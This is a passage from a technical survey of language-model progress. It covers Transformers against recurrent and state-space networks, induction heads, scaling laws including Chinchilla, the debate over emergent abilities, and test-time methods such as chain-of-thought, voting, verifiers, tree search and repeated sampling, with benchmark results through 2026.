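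RNMT+ still used attention over the source sentence, so this experiment provides little evidence about what would happen without attention. Using one attention head instead of several lowered RNMT+'s French score by 0.6 points and the Transformer's by 0.9. The test sentences were also short, which limits how much direct access to distant words could help.

### One leap or the end of a sequence

Most of the Transformer's parts were already in use when it appeared in 2017. Attention dated from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and layer normalization from 2016. Other researchers had used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarization, and convolutional translation models could already be trained in parallel. The Transformer looked like a sudden break because it removed the recurrent core of earlier systems. According to Vaswani and colleagues, it was the first sequence-to-sequence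 model to rely entirely on self-attention.

"Attention Is All You Need" also varied the Transformer's components one at a time. On a set of German sentences reserved for development, the base model scored 25.8. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points, removing dropout lowered it by 1.2, and using two layers instead of six lowered it by 2.1. Replacing the fixed position signal with a learned one made almost no difference. No single detail accounts for the result, although the paper did not test replacing self-attention with recurrence.

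A year later, it was still not obvious that recurrence would disappear. Chen and colleagues scored 41.1 on French with a Transformer for reading and an LSTM for writing, but only 39.9 with the roles reversed. Their best result, 41.7, came from stacking Transformer layers on top of a trained LSTM reader.

The Transformer's design came at the end of a fairly quick sequence of steps. Its translation scores continued a run of improvements, with a larger gain on German than on French. Its saving in training compute was more unusual. Gundlach and colleagues later found that its advantage over the LSTM in language modelling grew with training compute, so the 2017 translation results showed only part of its value.

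### Learning from context

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was clearer on longer texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers with equal numbers of weights, trained on the same web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the Transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens because they made less use of the preceding text.

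When a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on, researchers call this in-context learning. The term also covers learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In both cases, the weights stay fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of it to a simple mechanism that uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose that "Dursley" appears twice in a text, and that the model splits it into the tokens "Durs" and "ley":

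1. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The vector for "ley" now records that "Durs" came before it.
2. When "Durs" appears again, the second head searches for an earlier token that followed "Durs". It finds "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

The second head is called an induction head. It can repeat a sequence that never appeared in the training data, because its rule works for any pair of tokens. It can also cause mistakes. After "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice, the model became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

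Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

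To test whether the architecture was responsible, the researchers mixed some of the previous token's key into each token's key. This supplies the information that normally comes from the first head, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it. The experiment is strong evidence that a small structural change can make a new behaviour possible, but it concerns one-layer Transformers and does not show that other architectures cannot learn from context.

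Removing the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational, and some of those models had just 15 training snapshots available. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to larger language models, using artificial sequences of tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed no better than chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did better than chance but much worse than it had with them. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

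The Transformer architecture makes induction heads possible, but they form only during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time needed for them to form grows with the square of the context length. The researchers studied a simplified task and a modified Transformer, so the result may not hold for large language models.

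### Copying and recall

Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, which led researchers back to networks with a fixed-size memory. State-space models such as Mamba, released in 2023, update a hidden state as they process text, somewhat like an LSTM, but can be trained in parallel like a Transformer. They have no direct access to earlier tokens, so they are useful for testing how much that access matters.

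*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared Transformers with fixed-memory networks on copying strings. The paper proved that a network with a fixed-size memory must fail on more than half of random strings once the strings contain noticeably more information than the memory can hold. A two-layer Transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the Transformer's size. It finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original string and copies the token that follows them, much as an induction head does.

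In an experiment with two models of about 160 million weights each, a Transformer learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as a Mamba model needed. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 32-bit numbers, so Mamba had ample memory for the task in principle. The large gap must therefore come from what each network learned easily, not from the memory limit in the proof.

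When the training strings had at most 50 letters, both networks learned to copy them perfectly. As the strings grew longer than that, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the Transformer's fell gradually. An LSTM did badly in both tests, but it had only 40 million weights because Jelassi and colleagues could not get a larger one to train. The Transformer still made mistakes when a long sequence appeared twice in the string, because the repeated sequence left it unclear which copy to continue from.

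The same difference appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Pythia Transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a requested number in a list of names and phone numbers, even though the Mamba models had a lower loss on general text. A compute-equivalent gain based on average loss would favour Mamba here and not reflect its weakness at retrieval.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found where such a weakness appears in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models, some with attention and others with gated convolutions, which combine information from different positions using patterns fixed during training. They then separated the tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text, such as a surname after a first name, excluding pairs that were common in the training data. The table gives perplexity for models with about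 360 million weights. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | All tokens | Tokens that need recall | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

The recall tokens were only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the alternatives. On the other tokens, RWKV did slightly better than attention. Making a model larger did not easily close the recall gap. An attention model with 70 million weights had a perplexity of 2.41 on the recall tokens, while a Hyena model twenty times its size had 3.43.

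Arora and colleagues also showed that a network does not need full attention in every layer. Adding an input-dependent operation, such as attention only at repeated pairs of tokens, closed up to 97.4% of the gap. These experiments support the claim that recall is much easier to learn when the text itself determines which earlier tokens the network uses. The standard Transformer is one way of doing this.

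### Modifications and rivals since 2017

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, but most have had much smaller effects than the change from recurrence to attention. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications in a common setting and found that most brought little or no benefit there, although they had improved performance in their original papers.

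Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar result at small scale. They compared a modern Transformer with a version that lacked four later changes, including newer activation functions and position encodings. Each change they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the two networks improved with scale at almost the same rate.

Recurrent networks have improved too. Hochreiter's group in Linz, Austria, redesigned the LSTM as xLSTM, whose compute per token does not increase with the length of the text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), from the same university, compares it with Transformers of 80 million to 7 billion weights and reports that xLSTM consistently had a lower loss for the same compute. If independent tests confirm this, language models of these sizes do not need attention to be efficient. However, the Mamba results show that a model with a lower average loss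 can still have poor recall.

Hybrid models are designed to avoid this trade-off by keeping attention in some layers and using an operation that needs less computation in the rest. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, both released in China in the autumn of 2025, use full attention in about a quarter of their layers. The hybrids' results in the recall experiments suggest that this can work because a few layers with access to the whole text may be enough to find the relevant information.

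Most leading open models were still close to the 2017 design at the start of 2026. Skarupke's blog post from that January, *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, describes them as stacks of attention, matrix multiplication and normalization, with almost every detail changed. Many now divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, uses about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion weights for each token. It also alternates full attention with layers limited to a short window of nearby tokens, an option Vaswani and colleagues suggested for long texts in 2017. Skarupke credits the recent progress to many small improvements in architecture, data, hardware and training.

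## Scaling laws and larger models, 2017 to 2023

Most changes to the Transformer after 2017 had small effects, but the largest language models grew from about 100 million weights in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. Developers were willing to pay for this growth partly because researchers had found that a network's loss falls along a predictable curve as its size, data and compute increase.

### What a power law predicts

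*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that a Transformer's loss L falls with training compute C as

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

provided that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), which is 0.89. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the law predicts:

| Training compute | Loss | Probability given to the correct token (geometric average) |
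|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |

Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. This is a poor return, but a developer can calculate it before paying for the run.

### Power laws before Kaplan

Such curves are older than large Transformers. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several studies, the first from 2015, that found power laws relating error to the amount of training data. The broadest early study came from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to train networks on subsets of different sizes from four kinds of data. None of the networks was a Transformer. The last column below follows from the exponents they measured:

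| Task | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 74% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification (top-1 error) | 0.309 | 49% |

Within each task, better designs lowered the whole curve but left its slope almost unchanged. Two LSTMs of different depths and a recurrent highway network had nearly the same exponent for word prediction. Changing the optimizer for a character-level model lowered its loss by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

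That conclusion conflicts with the scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues later measured between the LSTM and the Transformer, unless most changes within a family of networks bring the same gain at every scale and replacing recurrence with attention is an exception. Hestness and colleagues mainly compared recurrent networks with one another, and they varied the amount of data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues varied compute.

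### Size matters more than shape

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. When they varied the networks' shape but kept the number of weights fixed, a network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, deviated clearly from the trend.

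With an exponent of 0.050, loss falls so slowly as compute grows that reducing it by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute. Shape still matters little compared with model size, which varied about two-millionfold in these experiments, but a developer with a fixed budget would want to get the shape right.

A scaling law is knowledge about training, not a change to a network. Developers can use it to forecast the loss of a large training run from a curve fitted to smaller ones, and to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. The second use changes the training recipe, sometimes with a large effect. At the time, researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped much earlier, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

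For a tenfold increase in compute, their rule called for about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as many tokens.

### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the forecast with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, except that some layers used a sparser form of attention. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The training data also grew, from 40 gigabytes of text to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), so a comparison between the two models does not isolate the effect of size.

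OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each, which better isolated the effect of model size. The loss followed the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

The models then attempted tasks without any further training. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem. The table gives few-shot accuracy on trivia questions, on adding two-digit numbers, and on recovering a word with random symbols inserted between its letters:

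| Weights | Trivia | Two-digit addition | Removing symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 27.3% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100.0% | 67.2% |

Trivia scores rose steadily with model size, while addition scores improved slowly up to 6.7 billion weights and then rose sharply. Memorization probably explains little of the arithmetic. A search of the training data found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

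Solved examples in the prompt also helped larger models more. On three-digit addition, 50 examples raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 1.4% to 8.4%, and the largest model's from 34% to 80%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability to learn from a prompt.

GPT-3 still had clear weaknesses. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system, and it could almost never reverse the letters of a word. But GPT-3 is strong evidence that scale alone, with almost no change to the architecture, can make a barely usable behaviour useful.

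### Chinchilla

Developers responded mostly by building larger networks. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had 280 billion weights, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each compute budget. Second, they fixed nine budgets, varied the model size, and found the lowest point of each loss curve. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. The best number of weights grew with compute C as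 C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, compared with Kaplan's C^0.73.

| Effect of 100 times the compute | Weights | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 29× | 3.5× |
| Equal scaling | 10× | 10× |

DeepMind tested this result by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter as many weights. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of other tests. A smaller part of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's newer optimizer and slightly different mixture of training text.

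The fitted formula helps explain the result:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of text, the second term is a penalty for having too few weights N, and the third is a penalty for training on too few tokens D. The values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) give:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
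| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 |

More weights would have improved Gopher very little, while more text would have improved it a good deal. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowered it by 0.09. The exact figures are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the loss formula and found that the formula's published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. A corrected fit still supported scaling weights and tokens about equally.

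Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's error mainly to the learning rate, which normally falls over the course of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through it. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the losses were worse than they would have been in runs planned to be that short. Short runs matter most at small budgets, so the fitted curve started with models that were too small and rose too steeply. Many of Kaplan's networks also had fewer than 100 million weights, and the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

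Tomer Porian and colleagues dispute the first explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result, removed the causes of the discrepancy one at a time, and found that the learning-rate decay was not essential. It came instead from leaving the last layer out of the compute count, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings that did not suit every size. All of these distort small runs more than large ones.

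Kaplan's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" contained a hint of the problem. It noted that, under its rule, data would grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what its law for data allowed. It estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 used a third of that compute a few months later. If data grows as C^0.5 instead, the two laws predict almost the same rate of improvement, and most of the conflict disappears.

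The correction changed neither architecture nor learning method. The amount of compute it saves depends on the size of the training budget. It also called for fewer weights at a given budget, and models with fewer weights take less compute to run. To reduce that compute further, developers have since trained models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

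### The dispute over emergent abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of such changes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

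Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden rise often comes from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long, that the test gives credit only if all five are right, and that the loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If errors on different tokens are independent, the scores are:

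| Training compute | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | All five tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% |
| 100× | 0.4 | 67% | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero and the second might get one or two right. In a graph of the last column, the ability would seem to appear at 100×, although the loss had been falling steadily.

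Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, most of the sharp rise became gradual. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was exact match. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models' loss on the correct answers was improving while their scores stayed flat.

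The argument does not explain every case. GPT-3's answers to two-digit sums have at most three digits. Even if each digit were a separate token, the few-shot scores would imply that accuracy per digit rose from about 49% at 6.7 billion weights to 82% at 13 billion, which is still a large change for a doubling in size. However, the team trained only one model of each size, and the apparent size of the jump depends heavily on the prompt. The 13-billion-weight model scored 15% with no examples, 73% with one and 55.5% with fifty.

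Some plateaus also remain when the scoring rule changes. Hestness and colleagues found that image networks trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per category did no better than guessing, by either accuracy or loss. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found a similar plateau in language models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of several sizes on the same text and plotted test scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On MMLU, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold remained with a smoother measure based on the probability the model gave each option.

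Their result implies that a small model can cross the same threshold as a large one if it trains for long enough or uses a more efficient recipe. Emergent abilities are therefore poorly described as things that large models can do and small ones can't. The match between loss and ability held for a fixed architecture, vocabulary and body of text. It does not carry over to different architectures. Mamba, for example, has a low average loss but is poor at retrieval.

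### When a gain counts as qualitative

A jump in a test score is weak evidence of a new kind of ability. Even if the jump still appears with a smoother measure, more test questions and a different prompt, these checks don't show what caused it. The GPT-3 models shared one basic design, so a large practical difference between two systems doesn't have to come from their architecture.

Calling an improvement qualitative can still be reasonable when the label refers to what people can do with the system. A calculator that gets each digit right 80% of the time is useless, but it becomes useful once it gets every digit right, even if its accuracy improved gradually.

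Failure at one scale is also weak evidence of an architectural limit. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing scores 50%. Its developers suspected that its architecture, which reads text only from left to right, might be partly to blame. Wei and colleagues pointed out that PaLM, a Google model that also read left to right, later scored above chance after training with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Changing the architecture or training on the specific task may still have required much less compute. BERT-Large, which reads in both directions and has about one five-hundredth as many weights as GPT-3, had already scored 69.6% after fine-tuning.

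## Prompting, sampling and selection in language models, 2021 to 2026

A trained language model's scores can vary greatly with how people use it. GPT-3, for example, had scored higher when its prompt included solved examples. From 2021, researchers found further gains by having models write out intermediate steps, by sampling many answers and choosing one, and by searching over partial answers, much as game programs search over moves. Most of the early experiments used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that each take two to eight steps.

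### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the working as well as the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt contained only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

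They wrote eight such examples and tested them on several families of models. The table gives the share of problems that Google's PaLM solved on GSM8K and on SVAMP, whose problems usually need fewer steps:

| PaLM's weights | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with working | SVAMP, answers only | SVAMP, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 48.2% | 46.7% |
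| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 69.4% | 79.0% |

Prompting the largest model to write out its working more than tripled its score on GSM8K without changing its weights. Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse when they wrote out their working, because their steps were fluent but illogical. The method also did little for one-step problems, many of which the largest model could already solve.

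A chain of thought gives a model more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement, Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA write a row of dots in place of the working. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 6.5% when it wrote only the answer and 14.3% when it wrote real working first. When it wrote the working after the answer, it solved 6.1%. The benefit therefore came from having the written steps available when the model produced its answer, at least for models not trained to use the dots.

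### Majority voting

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each problem and kept the most common final answer. This voting method, which they called self-consistency, raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model with 20 billion weights improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

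Voting works when correct solutions reach the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. If a model gets the right answer 20% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, 40 votes will nearly always pick the right one. But if the right answer still appears 20% of the time and one wrong answer appears 30% of the time, the vote will usually pick the wrong one, and more samples will make that more certain. Voting also needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Essays and computer programs are hard to count this way because two correct ones are rarely identical.

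### Best-of-k with a verifier

Another way to choose is to train a second network, called a verifier, to score the candidates. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did so in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct.
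3. They trained the verifier to predict these labels.

For each test problem, the system then wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights solved 35% of the test problems after fine-tuning alone and 55% after adding a verifier. The model that writes the solutions stays the same, but the verifier has to be trained, so this is only partly a process improvement.

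With a 6-billion-weight model and verifier, the score rose as candidates were added, up to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. They also found that further fine-tuning improved the model's single answers but made its sets of 100 answers to a problem less varied, so fewer problems had a correct solution among the 100.

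### Tree search over partial answers

Voting and verifiers judge only finished solutions, so an early mistake wastes the whole attempt. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had GPT-4 judge its partial solutions instead. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search runs as follows:

1. The model proposes first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
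2. It rates each set of remaining numbers as sure, maybe or impossible. The program asks for three ratings of each set and combines them.
3. The program keeps the five most promising sets and repeats the first two steps. From 4, 4 and 10, the model can reach 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24.

GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with a single chain of thought, 9% with a majority vote over 100 chains, and 74% with this search. About 60% of the single chains had gone wrong by the end of the first step. According to Davidson and colleagues, the search used about 70 nodes per puzzle with four model calls at each, or about 280 calls in total.

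The search depends on the model's ability to propose and judge steps. The older GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the puzzles with the same method. In small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct but obsolete word as impossible and abandoned the right branch. On GSM8K, where GPT-4 already scored 86% with a chain of thought, a simple tree search added only 4 points.

### How coverage grows with more attempts

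Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
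| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model rarely solves a problem in a single attempt, repeated sampling can make at least one success likely, but it cannot help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, rose smoothly with the number of samples on all five sets of mathematics and programming tasks it tested. The hardest was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

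If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. Actual coverage rose much more slowly because the chances were very unequal. The model soon solved the easy issues, and further attempts went mostly to issues it had little or no chance of solving. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a reanalysis of the same runs, estimates that the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−0.12), so ten times as many attempts would leave about three-quarters of the unsolved issues unsolved.

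The Game of 24 shows the same effect. If each chain of thought had a 4% chance of solving any given puzzle, 100 chains would solve 98% of the puzzles. In practice, they solved well below the 74% that tree search solved.

The model may be able to solve some of the 44% of issues that remained unsolved, since an issue with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt has about an 8% chance of remaining unsolved after 250 attempts. Some of the successes are also doubtful. For 34 of the 300 issues, the tests used to check solutions do not always give the same result for the same code, and making 250 attempts gives wrong solutions many chances to pass by luck.

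### From coverage to accuracy

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is anywhere in the pool, but a user needs to know which answer it is. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separate the two parts:

success = coverage × conversion

Conversion is the chance of submitting a correct candidate when the pool contains one. With a 5% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, coverage is 92%, but only 2.5 of the 50 candidates are correct on average. Choosing one at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. A selector that converts 60% of covered pools would raise success to 55%.

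The value of repeated sampling therefore depends on how easily somebody can check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof completely, so coverage and accuracy are nearly the same for proofs. The 56% coverage on SWE-bench Lite was measured with the benchmark's grading tests, which a programmer with a new issue would not usually have. *Large Language Monkeys* also found that accuracy with voting or learned scoring levelled off as the number of samples grew, while coverage kept rising.

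### Extra inference in place of a larger model

Davidson and colleagues expressed gains of this kind as compute-equivalent gains, as the PaLM results above illustrate. The 62-billion-weight model solved 29.9% of GSM8K with a chain of thought, while the 540-billion-weight model solved 17.9% without one. If both trained on about the same amount of text, the larger model used about 8.7 times the training compute, so the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was more than 8.7 on this test. On SVAMP, the same prompting made the 62-billion-weight model slightly worse, a gain below 1.

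Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating 100 solutions and scoring each with a verifier as large as the model takes roughly 200 times the computation of one answer, nearly seven times what a model 30 times as large would need to answer once. The smaller model uses less computation overall only if it answers so few questions that the computation saved in training exceeds the extra used in answering.

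In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared small models given extra inference compute with larger models from the same family, at equal total FLOP and mainly on mathematics. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, a smaller model can match a much larger one if the extra compute is well allocated, but only on problems it already solves some of the time. This fits how coverage works, since drawing more samples makes at least one correct answer more likely only if the model has some chance of producing one. The study did not include the compute used to select an answer in the FLOP total.

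### Low-cost models against Claude Opus 5.5

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SELF-POT, a benchmark that charges every model call in dollars, including calls for selection and criticism. They tested five low-cost reasoning models on 350 tasks and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, answering once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the five in every domain:

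| Domain | Tasks | Flash, answering once | Flash, best result with extra inference | Opus 5.5, answering once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming | 100 | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Workflows in apps | 160 | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Work in a computer terminal | 30 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Extra inference never let Flash catch up with Opus where Flash had started behind. In programming, Flash was already ahead with a single answer, and Opus also scored 99 once the researchers supplied a software library its programs needed. In mathematics, Flash got 52 answers right at a full price of $0.18 per problem, compared with $0.10 for Opus. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, Flash was slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

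Programming gave the clearest results on selection. Each of the five models wrote three programs for each of the 100 problems, and Yang and colleagues compared different ways of choosing among them. The candidates included a correct program for 457 of the 500 combinations of model and problem.

| How the submission was chosen | Correct, out of 500 | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer, with no selection | 419 | |
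| The model judges its own three programs | 376 | 82% |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the judge returns no usable choice | 437 | 96% |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 | 99% |

When the model chose among three candidates, the result was worse than with a single candidate. Most of that loss came from cases where the judging step returned no usable choice, and falling back to the first available program recovered 61 submissions. Selecting with public examples still worked better, and it cost 12% to 49% less because it needed no judging calls. In the 98 pools that mixed correct and incorrect programs, this method picked a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with the fallback.

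Mathematics problems do not come with such examples. On these problems, the judge with the same fallback gave a correct answer for 186 of 292 pools and a three-way vote did so for 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-Next, one of the five models, generated a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30, because its judge chose a wrong candidate for the other eight.

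### Tasks with irreversible actions

The results were weakest for agents, which are models that take actions through software. An agent that has sent a message or deleted a file cannot discard the attempt and start over, so SELF-POT's agents wrote several plans and carried out only the one they chose. On app workflows, this lowered the average success rate of the five models by more than 4 percentage points. Having Flash review its own progress after every two steps lowered its score from 78 workflows to 55.

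The planning results provide little evidence about whether comparing plans is useful, because many runs failed before choosing a plan. Planning or choosing failed in as many as 117 of the 160 workflows for GPT-OSS-120B and 159 for MiniMax M2.5. The loss from self-review is harder to attribute to such failures, although it comes from one model and one way of organizing the review.

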